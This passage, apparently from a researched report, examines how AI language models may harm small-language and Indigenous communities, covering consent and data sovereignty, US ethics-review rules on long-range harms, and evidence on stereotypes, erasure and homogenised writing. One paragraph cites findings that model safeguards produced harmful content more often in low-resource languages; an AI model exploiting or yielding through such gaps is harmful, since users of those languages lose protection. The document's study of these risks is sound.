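The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, gives rights to peoples as well as to their individual members. It calls on governments to seek "free, prior and informed consent" before taking measures that may affect an Indigenous people. That means asking the people before the decision, giving them the relevant facts, and letting them refuse without pressure. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and most of its duties fall on states, so a company can't breach it as it could a contract. It also doesn't cover every community that speaks a small language, because many minorities aren't Indigenous peoples.

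Garba, Hall-Lipsy and Barraza distinguish two kinds of participation under the declaration. In internal participation, a people decides its own affairs through its own institutions, as when a tribe runs a language archive. In external participation, it influences decisions that others make, as when a tribe advises an AI company on a release. So far, Indigenous groups have achieved much more internal participation than external.

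The best-known example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs collectively to five *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that it built a speech recognition model from about 1,000 hours of recordings, which the contributors still own. Te Hiku's licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, allows others to use its data only for the benefit of Māori and forbids uses such as surveillance. When Te Hiku obtained archive recordings from the public broadcaster RNZ, it also accepted terms that barred making money from access to them or reusing them in ways the parties hadn't agreed to (RNZ (2024)).

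In a newer project, Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng at the University of Waikato have gone further by asking which Māori community should be in charge. They built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from under eight hours of recordings of one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. In a test, 68 fluent speakers told the real voice from the synthetic one only 65% of the time. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that ordinary intellectual property law gives the voice to Katipa, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. Keegan has therefore not released the model publicly and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi. In the long run, Keegan wants each iwi to own a language model trained on its own speech, instead of a single model for all Māori.

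Katipa's affiliation with three iwi could have made it impossible to say who should decide, but Keegan approached all three, which answers part of Juengst's objection. Approaching every affiliated group is much easier with one speaker than with text from thousands of people.

Many Indigenous groups use the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) as a general standard for data. The principles are meant to correct the assumption that more open data is always better. How much they cover depends on what counts as a people's data. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) describes a broad definition of Māori data that includes anything about Māori people or culture, or about environments in which Māori have rights or interests. Taken literally, this definition would cover a newspaper's report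 on a Māori politician, which few people would want the politician's iwi to control. An iwi has a much stronger claim to control recordings that its elders made for their grandchildren.

Other recent projects show how easily developers could mistake the help of a few speakers for a community's approval. For speech models in three Kenyan languages, native speakers checked spellings and told the developers which marks in the transcripts weren't spoken words. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) says this did not replace community governance. In *IKTRACE* (2026), Inuit partners asked for control over knowledge, language and how others write about their communities. The project's software finds Indigenous knowledge in academic papers and prepares it for community members to check. Its designers got feedback from experts close to the communities, but the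 members themselves had not yet evaluated it. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement in Papua New Guinea, where the community runs a platform for documenting the Hula language. It also cites evidence from the Pacific that community-led work can produce larger and better collections than visiting linguists do.

None of this lets a community stop a general-purpose model from using its language. ChatGPT writes fluent standard Māori, which it learned from text and audio that Keegan says companies scraped without any Māori input. It is too late for Māori to give or refuse prior consent for that material. Te Hiku can refuse to hand over its archive, and may get better terms if a company wants it, but it has no say in the next ChatGPT release.

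### Asking the public how a model should behave

Some developers have invited outsiders to help write the rules their models follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and Siddarth, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and the researchers trained a model on the result. The model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules in response.

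These projects bring in people whom developers wouldn't otherwise hear from, but they are a poor way to protect a small community. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. A small group may also be missing from the sample entirely. In a country of 40 million people, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one of the 40,000 speakers on average, and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

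A developer could instead survey 1,000 of the speakers. If 60% of them wanted the model, that would be a good estimate of opinion, accurate to within about three percentage points, but it wouldn't be the community's decision. The developer chose the question, and the people in the sample answered it separately. Nobody authorised them to commit the others, and they have no way to bargain over conditions or to withdraw their agreement if the developer breaks its promises.

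A survey's result can depend on whether it asks people about their own choice or the whole group's. In the earlier example, switching to the assistant helped each person but hurt everyone once all 10,000 had switched. All 10,000 could truthfully say yes if a pollster asked "Would you use it?", but they would have reason to say no if the pollster explained the figures and asked "Should we all have it?" Surveys should ask the second question, but people need time to argue about it before their answers mean much.

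Some speakers could also meet for several weekends, hear from the developer and from teachers, and propose conditions, such as releasing a speech tool for blind users first and delaying the homework helper until the schools have better materials in the language. By Gallo and colleagues' test, the participants could speak for the community only if the other speakers accepted the meeting, and some probably wouldn't. The developer should at least tell everyone beforehand whether the participants can stop the release or only comment on it.

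## How far ahead a review should look

When speakers of a small language meet a model's developer, the change that worries them most may take decades to appear. Since 1981, American ethics committees have been instructed to leave distant effects out of the risks they weigh. Research ethicists still disagree about how much this instruction forbids and whether it should stay.

### The long-range effects exclusion

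Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), part of the Common Rule, a committee must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits and to the importance of the expected knowledge. When it assesses those risks, the committee "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." The rule's only example is a study's influence on public policy.

The sentence comes from the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report. An earlier version appears in the commission's *Institutional Review Boards* (1978), published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The example there was public policy "affecting a segment of the population", so the commissioners had groups in mind. They also wrote that a university could consider such effects when deciding whether to host a study, and that the committee could advise the university. HHS,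 the department's successor, kept the exclusion in its *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (1981) but dropped both the reference to a segment of the population and the passage about advice. A committee can still write to the university's president if it foresees trouble for a minority.

Bradford Gray, a sociologist on the commission's staff, wrote in 1980 that the commissioners had debated the question intensively. Gray still found it "very troublesome" and expected the argument to continue.

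### Reasons for the exclusion

Doerr and Meeder (2022) suggest in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* that the commissioners were responding to researchers' fears that committees would block vital studies for the sake of the public good. Their evidence includes an interview in which commissioner Albert Jonsen called it a "slippery slope" to let the good of the community justify research. Jonsen was talking about the principle of justice, though, so linking his remark to the exclusion is partly a guess.

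The exclusion is easier to defend on practical grounds. A finding about the genetics of addiction might lead to better treatment, harsher laws or nothing at all, and a hospital committee has no good way to tell which. Letting its members reject the study because of their forecast would give them great power over research based on very little knowledge.

They might also abuse that power. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009) recounts how sociologists objected in 1966 to the first federal plans for reviewing their work. The American Sociological Association warned that a local committee "may be incompetent or biased" and could threaten the freedom of research. Committee members free to consider policy effects could reject a study of policing because they disliked its likely conclusion. Institutions can also have a stake in the results. *Institutional review board challenges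 related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* gives the example of a state health department reviewing a study whose findings might oblige the department to act.

The exclusion makes the committee's weighing lopsided. A committee counts the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour but ignores any damage the knowledge may do, even to the participants, as Hausman notes in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007). Hausman doubts that the people who wrote the rule thought knowledge was always beneficial. People might be better off, for example, if scientists had never learned to make nuclear weapons. Hausman sees the presumption that knowledge is beneficial as a way of giving committees a task they can carry out.

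Committees interpret the exclusion differently. Doerr and Meeder have met professionals who treat it as absolute and others who think "should not" leaves them a choice. Doerr and Meeder want regulators to reconsider it for AI research on health data, where findings can quickly become algorithms that affect whole groups. Their example is a widely used system that estimated how sick patients were partly from what their care had cost. Because Black patients had less access to care, the system underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

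### SACHRP's four tests

In March 2022 SACHRP, the committee that advises the health secretary, tried to work out which harms to people outside a study a committee should consider. It accepted the exclusion as a useful boundary and proposed four tests:

- **Probability:** how likely the harm is.
- **Magnitude:** how severe or extensive it would be.
- **Foreseeability:** whether reviewers could reasonably anticipate it, for instance from similar studies. An unforeseeable harm may still turn out to be common.
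- **Causal proximity:** how directly the harm follows from the research, as opposed to depending on a chain of later events.

A committee starts by asking who besides the participants might be exposed to risk. It sets aside risks no greater than those of daily life, then applies the tests to the rest. If another body, such as a biosafety committee, has more expertise, it can rely on that body's review. For the remaining risks, it can ask for changes to the study or to how researchers publish the results, and consider whether to warn the people exposed.

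Most of the difficult decisions turn on causal proximity, which SACHRP explains with examples:

| Study | Harm within scope | Harm outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression in younger brothers of adolescents with juvenile records | Stigma for the families | Later policies that put such families under surveillance or force them into "boot camp-like" programmes |
| A cluster of adolescent suicides | Publication exposes private information and stigmatises the community | Insurers refuse life insurance to the families |
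| Deliberate exposure of a volunteer to an infection | A relative catches it | The relative has a rare toxic reaction to an off-label treatment |

Stigma and policy are less distinct than the table suggests. Stigma also depends on what other people do, since someone has to read about the study and think worse of the families. But researchers can reduce stigma by withholding the name of a town or choosing their words carefully, whereas they have little control over legislators.

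SACHRP applies the test even to harms that are almost certain. If an operation will probably leave half the participants with a long recovery, their families are likely to suffer in some way. But how much they suffer depends on each family's circumstances, so SACHRP considers serious harm to them remote and leaves it out. This is hard to accept, because the loss of income while a family's main earner is in bed is at least as predictable as the stigma a publication will cause.

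SACHRP often mentions communities and wants committees to consider direct effects on them, but it defines the people it wants to protect as "living individuals". A committee can therefore count the shame that members of a tribe feel, but the tribe has no standing of its own. Read strictly, the definition also excludes children not yet born and the dead Havasupai donors whose blood was kept in a freezer. SACHRP isn't entirely strict about this, since it also mentions genetic research that could affect participants' descendants. Excluding future children matters a great deal when a language could be lost, because they would grow up without it.

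### Who should consider distant harms?

Carolyn Chapman and colleagues argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2025 that the exclusion and the rules around it need another look. They want researchers and committees to consider group harm systematically, and researchers to tell participants about it when asking for consent. They admit that someone would have to define minimal risk for a group, which is difficult. The journal printed 15 commentaries and an editorial alongside the article. In their reply, *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), Chapman and colleagues said their main goal was to start a discussion about what, if anything, to do.

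The editorial, *Looking Beyond the IRB* by Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), agrees that researchers should prevent group harm but opposes both proposals. Committees are already overloaded, and their members often lack training. Consent is a poor protection because someone who refuses to join a study can still be harmed if other members of the group take part. If one of the 200 Havasupai donors had refused, researchers could have learned much the same about the tribe from the other 199 samples. Researchers should still tell people about the risk. Some would refuse because they didn't want to contribute to harming their relatives, and others might alert the tribal council.

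Hausman objects more fundamentally to giving committees this job. They belong to particular universities, don't coordinate with each other and don't represent the people research findings may affect. They also review only research on human subjects, although a discovery about plants or materials can do just as much harm. Hausman thinks people who face such risks should have some say in the rules, so representative institutions should make those rules.

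One of Hausman's own examples shows the weakness of this division of labour. Doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to give a dying patient a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The operation might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The ethics committee confined itself to the patient's interests, but only after hearing that others had been alerted to the danger. If there had been nobody to alert, its narrow view of its job would have been reckless. Hausman came close to conceding this at a workshop held by the federal Office for Human Research Protections. According to OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), Hausman repeated the case against using ethics committees to protect outsiders, then asked what other institution could do it. (The organisers had left risks from the knowledge gained in research off the agenda.)

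In Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, researchers who apply for a grant describe how their project could harm society or groups within it and what they will do about it. Faculty from several disciplines discuss the plan with them, and the university releases the money only after they complete the process. In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues evaluated the first year, when the review was used with an AI grant programme. All the researchers who responded were willing to use it again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. With so few responses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The problems the panel raised most often included harm to minority groups.

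These results are encouraging but limited, because the evaluators had helped to create the review and a researcher who feels influenced by it hasn't necessarily prevented any harm. Waeiss and colleagues, some of whom took part in that evaluation, worry that a larger version could turn into a checklist. For AI developers, the review's timing may be the most useful part. A team that has to discuss minority languages before it gets money for training can still change its data. If the discussion happens a week before launch, the team can do little except delay the launch.

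### Is the United States alone?

Waeiss and colleagues write that the United States is the only country that prohibits ethics committees from considering downstream consequences, including group harm. Other major guidelines do cover such consequences. Canada's national policy says that research in fields such as genetics and anthropology may present risks to communities and societies. Australia's National Statement tells committees that review transplants from animals to consider public safety. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to assess risks to groups, and the CIOMS guidelines note that published results can stigmatise groups.

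That is good evidence that the American rule is unusual, but only a country-by-country survey could show that no other country has one like it. These guidelines also don't show that committees elsewhere look very far ahead. A Canadian committee could consider stigma that might arise next year without considering effects on public policy twenty years from now.

The claim also overstates the limits on American committees. The exclusion covers the long-range effects of *applying* knowledge, and SACHRP thinks committees may consider stigma that follows directly from a study or its publication. Many committees already consider direct risks to people outside a study.

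### Two harms from an AI model

An AI developer could borrow SACHRP's four tests, and they would work well for some harms to groups. Suppose an army drove a people out of its valley a century ago, but a new model tells users that the people left voluntarily to find work. Testers ask about the expulsion in 200 different ways and get the false account 60 times. Now compare this with a fall in the use of a small language over the ten years after a release, because families find the model more useful in the national language. (The evidence that models have such effects is a separate matter.)

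| | False history | Language decline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Testers can estimate it: 30% of answers in this case | Very uncertain |
| Magnitude | Insulting, and serious if schools or courts rely on it | Possibly very large and hard to reverse |
| Foreseeability | Good, if reviewers ask people who know the history | Reviewers can foresee the possibility but not its size |
| Causal proximity | Close: the falsehood is in the model's answer | Remote: it depends on years of choices by parents, pupils and schools |

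The false history is clearly within scope, and the developer can correct it before release. If a court later rejected the people's land claim after a judge read the model's account, SACHRP would probably call that harm remote, but correcting the account would still help prevent it.

The language decline fails the proximity test no matter how large it is, because it depends on a chain of choices and some people could choose differently. SACHRP excludes harms that depend on such a chain, even when they are foreseeable. If reviewers applied the minimal-risk threshold to one user at a time, they would probably exclude this harm even earlier. In the earlier example of 10,000 speakers, each switch harmed every member far less than ordinary daily annoyances do, but together the switches left everyone worse off.

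The proximity test is easier to justify for research than for a product launch. The American exclusion covers what other people may later do with knowledge a researcher has published. A developer that releases a model is already applying its knowledge, and it usually earns money each time a family uses the product. The language could decline because families use the product as the developer hoped. Academic freedom is also a much weaker reason for the test here, since a homework helper isn't a scholarly finding.

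Speculation is still a problem, because nobody can forecast a language's use ten years ahead with much confidence, and a developer that reviews itself is tempted to call distant benefits likely and distant harms speculative. Reviewers could reasonably keep using proximity to judge how much evidence to demand and what they can fix themselves, but they shouldn't drop a large harm for being distant without recording it.

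### Attributing a slow decline to one release

Even if the language declines, it will be hard to tell how much one model contributed. Suppose the community has 5,000 children under ten. In the decade before the release, the share who speak the language fell from 70% to 60%. Ten years after the release, it is 40%. If the old trend had continued, the share would have been 50%, so the extra fall is ten percentage points, or 500 children.

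Some of those 500 would have stopped learning the language for other reasons, such as a school closure. If researchers could somehow establish that AI models account for half of the extra fall, that would be 250 children. A developer with 40% of the local users would have a proportional share of 100 children. If it released five models over the decade, its share would be 20 children per release, or 0.4% of the total, which a reviewer might well call negligible.

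The developer could get an even smaller number by asking what would have happened if it hadn't released its model. Most families might have used a competitor's instead, in which case the release made almost no difference. Every developer could say the same and all be right, even though together their models led 250 children to grow up without the language. Parfit warned about the same mistake when individuals make it.

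A reviewer should therefore consider the combined effect of all similar models before asking what this developer ought to do about its part. The proportional share is a convention for dividing responsibility, not a measurement. It would also be unfair to blame the developer for the fall from 70% to 60%, which happened before its model existed.

### Monitoring after release

A developer can settle some questions after launch. The national commission wanted ethics committees to keep reviewing studies after approving them, with reports at least once a year for riskier ones and the power to suspend a study that caused unexpected serious harm. At the OHRP workshop, the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman said that ordinary safety reporting may miss harm to outsiders because people don't report what they aren't looking for. A developer that waits for complaints is unlikely to learn of harm to a language,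 because few users will report that they have started speaking a different language to their baby.

The developer would need figures from before the release to measure the model's effect. Its logs record which language people type in but not which they speak at home, so someone would have to survey families, preferably under rules the community has agreed to. Comparing two similar communities would also help. Suppose the developer releases the model in one and delays it for two years in the other. The share of parents who speak the small language to their toddlers falls from 60% to 54% in the first and from 61% to 59% in the second. The drop is four points larger in the first community, which is a first estimate of the model's effect.

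The four-point difference is a very rough estimate. If each survey sampled 400 new parents, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the model might have had no effect or a much larger one. Interviewing the same parents again or including more communities would improve the estimate. But families in the second community could also use a competitor's model in the meantime, and the two communities might have been diverging anyway.

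Monitoring could still reveal a decline early enough for the developer to act, provided it had decided in advance what it would do. It might improve the model in the small language, pay for teaching materials or withdraw a feature, though it can't withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A public body could do the surveys better than any one company, since it could follow the combined effect of every model in use and would have no product to defend. It would need to ask about toddlers, because by the time a decline shows up in school enrolment, it is already several years old.

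## How language models can harm cultural and linguistic communities

The best evidence that models harm a small language would come from surveys of which language parents speak to their toddlers. Such surveys are slow and expensive, and researchers have mostly studied the text and images that models produce, which is easier. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does from its effects in the world. A researcher can run a model a thousand times and count how often it describes a people as backward, but has to study readers to find out whether they then think less of that people.

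Corvi and colleagues also hold that such an output entrenches an unfair social hierarchy as soon as the model produces it, because the output repeats that hierarchy. This definition is reasonable, but a developer can't use it to predict how much damage an output will do.

Models could harm a community by at least seven routes, and for several of them the evidence comes from outputs alone.

| Route | Who bears the harm | What the evidence covers |
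|---|---|---|
| Worse answers and weaker safeguards in small languages | Members | Model outputs |
| Stereotypes that vary with the language of the prompt | Members | Model outputs |
| Cultural erasure | Members, and possibly the community's standing | Model outputs |
| Details from the wrong culture | Members, and possibly a shared tradition | Model outputs and the reactions of 25 people |
| Writing that becomes more alike | Mainly the community | Changes in what people write |
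| Machine-made text in a small language | Mainly the community | Text on real websites, but not its later effects |
| Use of recordings and texts without agreement | Contributors and the community | A known practice, with little measurement of its effects |

### Worse answers and weaker safeguards

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, but most of the world's languages have little text online. A model may therefore misinterpret a question in one of these languages or give a fluent but wrong answer. Bonaventure Dossou learned that a popular model had labeled Fon, which his mother and millions of others speak in and around Benin, "a fictional language". A journalist got the same result, according to *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, a 2024 article in The Atlantic.

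*Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) reports that models consistently do well on questions about the United States and poorly on those about underrepresented cultures, and that safeguards against dangerous answers are weaker in languages with little training data. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in such languages as in widely used ones, even when users weren't trying to get round the safeguards. Those models are now several generations old, so the ratio may be quite different today.

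This mainly harms individual members of the community. If a mother asks in Fon about her baby's fever and gets bad advice, she and the baby suffer. The language itself might also be harmed later if people like her switched to asking in French, but these studies measured answers and did not track whether people switched.

Answers in smaller languages have also improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that on translated exam questions, GPT-4 did better in 24 of 26 languages, including Welsh and Swahili, than its predecessor had done in English. But answers in English have kept improving too. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 75% in a small language and from 70% to 90% in the national one. The gap has halved and everyone gets better answers, but a student still has a reason to do homework in the national language.

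Translated exams may also make the gap look smaller than it is. *Position* (2026) cites a finding that 28% of the questions in one widely used exam depend on culturally sensitive knowledge. A developer that aims for high scores on translations of that exam may produce a model that can answer questions about Western concepts in many languages.

### Stereotypes that change with the language

For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models from ten companies write short stories in ten languages. Each request specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a particular religion, and a situation, such as a job interview, and the model invented the rest. With 79 facts and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models and languages. The researchers looked for traits that appeared together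 at least twice as often as expected, then asked 247 people in Britain which of these associations reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and about 200 harmless ones. In their stories, all of the models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. A single story about a Jewish banker isn't necessarily objectionable, and the pattern appears only across thousands of stories.

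The harmful associations a model produced depended heavily on the language of the request, and about half appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to associate Latin American immigrants with little education. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages tied to developing countries. In a given language, models generally produced fewer harmful associations about the majority group among its speakers and more about protected minorities.

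Christians were an exception, since harmful associations about them were more common in the languages of mostly Christian countries. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that the label stands in for another social identity. In English stories, a "Christian" character was often a working-class Latin American immigrant and was portrayed with stereotypes about that group.

More capable models did no better, and if anything slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, scores 99.7% on a standard test of recognising bias, yet it still wrote stereotyped stories. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes helped, but encouraging them to include diverse characters did not. The models' own ratings of the associations broadly matched the British panel's but underestimated the harm of stereotypes about education, income, religion and immigration, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model to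 check its own stories for these.

Newer models have replaced several of those in the study, but it is still good evidence about today's models because it is recent and its results were similar across companies. It probably undercounts the harm outside English. Almost 90% of the raters were white, and a British rater may not recognise an insult that would be obvious to a Hindi speaker. The ten languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia and no Indigenous language. The researchers found no clear relationship between the amount of training text in a language and the number of harmful associations, so nobody can simply extrapolate to the languages the study left out.

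The people at risk are individual members of the groups, such as a Muslim teenager who keeps reading about the same character in stories for school. The study didn't test whether reading such stories changes anyone's beliefs.

### Cultural erasure

Cultural erasure occurs when a model's output omits a community or reduces it to a few simplified traits. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues borrowed the idea from media studies and looked for both forms in Google models that are now obsolete.

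In a study of how language models simplify cultures, researchers had PaLM, a 2022 model, describe 50 cities, and raters marked the themes in each of 2,500 descriptions. Culture came up in 21% of the descriptions of African cities, significantly less often than for cities in Europe, North America or Latin America. Economic conditions came up in 20% of the descriptions of African cities, more often than for any other continent. Of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most, eight were Western. A pupil in Lagos who asked PaLM about her own city would have been more likely than a pupil in Vienna to read about trade and poverty, and less likely to read about music and architecture.

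To study omission, researchers asked applications built on PaLM 2 which city to visit for purposes such as art, history or a spiritual journey. Southern Europe came up in 49% of the 280 answers and Western Europe in 41%. Eight of the world's 22 regions never came up, including West, East and Central Africa. London accounted for every mention of Northern Europe and Paris for 94% of the mentions of Western Europe, while the answers for Southern Europe named ten different cities.

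Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes that Qadri and colleagues treated places as minimally represented if they came up in fewer than 10% of answers. But the average answer mentioned about 2.4 regions, so an even spread would have put each region in only about 11% of answers. Australia and New Zealand came up in 2.9% of answers, the same as North Africa, and few people would say that a model was erasing Australia. The complete absence of most of sub-Saharan Africa is much stronger evidence of erasure.

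Erasure could harm individual members of a community, such as a guide in Dakar who gets hired by fewer tourists. It could also damage the community's standing if people everywhere learn about the world from models that leave the community out. The study didn't measure either effect. Current models may do much better than PaLM, but *Position* still lists it as an open question which cultures models are most likely to erase or distort, and whether developers can predict this before release.

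A model can also replace a user's language variety with another. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) gives the example of Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, which a model may turn into Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that isn't the user's mother tongue. The paper attributes this to training that favours frequent forms over rare ones. The argument is theoretical, and many Moroccans are used to reading formal Arabic, so some may not mind. But if a model always answers in formal Arabic, Darija speakers have one less place to write as they speak.

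### Details from the wrong culture

A model can also include a culture but mix up its details. For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures* (2024), Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups in late 2023 with 25 people from different parts of India. The participants proposed prompts, the researchers ran them on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, and each group discussed the pictures.

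In one study, an image generator given the prompt "Indian breakfast" put dishes from several regions on one plate. It made four pictures for each prompt, so it could have shown four regional breakfasts, as participants had expected. All four seemed to include fried eggs, which offended a vegetarian from Gujarat. In another set of pictures, dancers had the dress and posture of Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, but their head ornaments sat above the forehead, whereas Odissi dancers wear theirs near the back of the head. Women who looked as if they came from one region wore saris in the style of another.

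Ghosh and colleagues call this cultural misappropriation. They also describe exoticism, which exaggerates a few features of a culture. Women kept appearing in saris even when participants asked for Western clothes, and a woman "from South Bombay", one of the richest districts in the country, looked like a poor villager.

The participants were annoyed, and one called the pictures demeaning. This effect was real but small, and the setting was artificial. The harm would become collective if, for example, costume makers began to copy the wrong headgear and dancers gradually forgot the right one. Traditions change all the time, and a dancer who deliberately borrows from another style isn't harming anyone. The concern is that traditions could change by mistake, which so far is hypothetical. Image generators have also improved greatly since 2023, so these particular errors are weak evidence about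 current ones.

### Writing that becomes more alike

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of language or cultural expression when many people use the same model. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, links it to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for possible next words into probabilities. Common expressions get most of the probability, so the model produces rare ones less often. If most of the training text about festivals concerns Christmas, a model completing "My favourite festival is" will tend to suggest Christmas, even to someone in Delhi.

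This happened in an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Sixty-five participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept each one with a single key, while the rest wrote without suggestions.

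The researchers used software to score how similar the essays were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 when written without suggestions and 0.54 when written with them. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans' writing moved towards the Indians'. A program also guessed each writer's country from the leave emails, which contained few obvious cultural references. It was right 83% of the time for emails written without suggestions, but only 60% of the time for emails written with them.

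The essays about Diwali show the detail that was lost. One person who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but otherwise wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian essays, so better grammar doesn't explain the change. With suggestions, the Indians' vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', but the two groups' essays became harder to tell apart.

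Both groups also finished faster with suggestions, the Indians by 35% and the Americans by 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Indians accepted more suggestions but gained less from each, so Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that the Americans gained more is true only per accepted suggestion. The experiment is good evidence that suggestions change how people write while they are using them. It covered one session of very short essays, so it can't show whether the Indians would write differently the next day.

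The evidence from published writing is less clear. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess authors' native language from their English and tested them on 1,200 abstracts of papers about language technology. The authors belonged to eight groups, including British and American English. The better classifier was right 73% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025. But most of that fall had already appeared in papers from 2016 to 2022, when machine translation improved sharply but few people had chatbots. The further drop after 2022 was too small to distinguish from chance.

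European authors began to use "a" and "the" less often, as East Asian authors already did, so not all authors were converging on American English. Authors' native languages generally became harder to detect over time, but papers by French and Chinese authors did not follow this trend. The researchers had to infer native languages from names and workplaces, which must have produced some mistakes. When they had recent models rewrite the abstracts, native languages became even harder to detect than they had become over time. The effect could therefore grow as more authors let a model rewrite whole papers.

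Choosing a different company's model may not keep people's writing from becoming more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which writing converged even when people used models from different developers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which models preserved the main content but made the writing simpler and more uniform.

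When language models edit regional English, politeness may be the part of the style they are most likely to remove. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested how five small open models edited 1,490 texts, most of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. When asked to make a text more professional, the models changed "Kindly do the needful" to "Please complete the task". They removed 72% of politeness markers such as "kindly" and "respected sir", but only 37% of regional vocabulary. The paper also reports two inconsistent overall rates of loss, 10% and 53%, so the comparison between kinds of marker is more useful than either total.

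Adding an instruction to preserve "cultural voice" takes little effort and reduced the losses by 29%, but most of the loss remained. A model sometimes kept the word "kindly" but lost the deference it expresses. The model that kept the most regional features also changed the meaning of the texts the most, so it would not necessarily be the best editor.

People often want this kind of editing. An engineer in Chennai who asks for a more professional email to a client in Chicago may be glad to lose "do the needful". *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites a similar trade-off in fiction, where ideas from a model made individual stories better but more like one another. Each person can gain while the group loses something, as in the invented case of speakers switching to a dominant language. The loss here may be modest, since a rise in similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 leaves most of the difference in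 place. Indian English also has newspapers, novels and many millions of speakers to keep it going, so it is much better protected than a variety with few writers.

### Machine-made text in small languages

When Kenneth Wehr, a German fascinated by Greenland, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021, he began by deleting almost all of it because he thought it had no chance of surviving otherwise. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes his work and similar problems with machine translation in other editions. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-made text.

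The "spiral" in the article's title begins when someone uses a model to translate articles into a language it handles poorly. The errors are published online with the articles, where developers collect text to train the next model. For a small language, Wikipedia may be one of the few large sources they can find. The next model learns the errors, and people use it to write more articles.

Faulty machine translations do much more harm to Wikipedia editions in small languages than to those in large ones, because they make up a larger share of the text. Suppose an edition has 1,000 articles by fluent writers, in which 2% of the sentences are faulty. If enthusiasts add 1,000 machine translations of similar length, in which 30% of the sentences are faulty, the error rate for the whole edition rises to 16%. If they added the same translations to the English Wikipedia, which has about seven million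 articles, its error rate would hardly change.

The harm is collective because nobody in particular owns a language's written record and every speaker may need it. A learner who picks up a wrong verb ending from Wikipedia will have trouble recognizing the mistake, especially with few other texts to compare. Fluent speakers may also stop contributing to a site full of nonsense.

Machine-made text is already on real websites, so this finding isn't only about what models could do. However, the figures are rough, and a page that contains some machine translation isn't necessarily bad. The later steps of the spiral are plausible, but these estimates don't establish them. A developer can break the spiral by leaving suspect pages out of its training data, but only if it employs people who can read them. The Greenlandic edition also needed clearing out before ChatGPT existed, so recent models can't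 be the only cause.

### Use of recordings and texts without agreement

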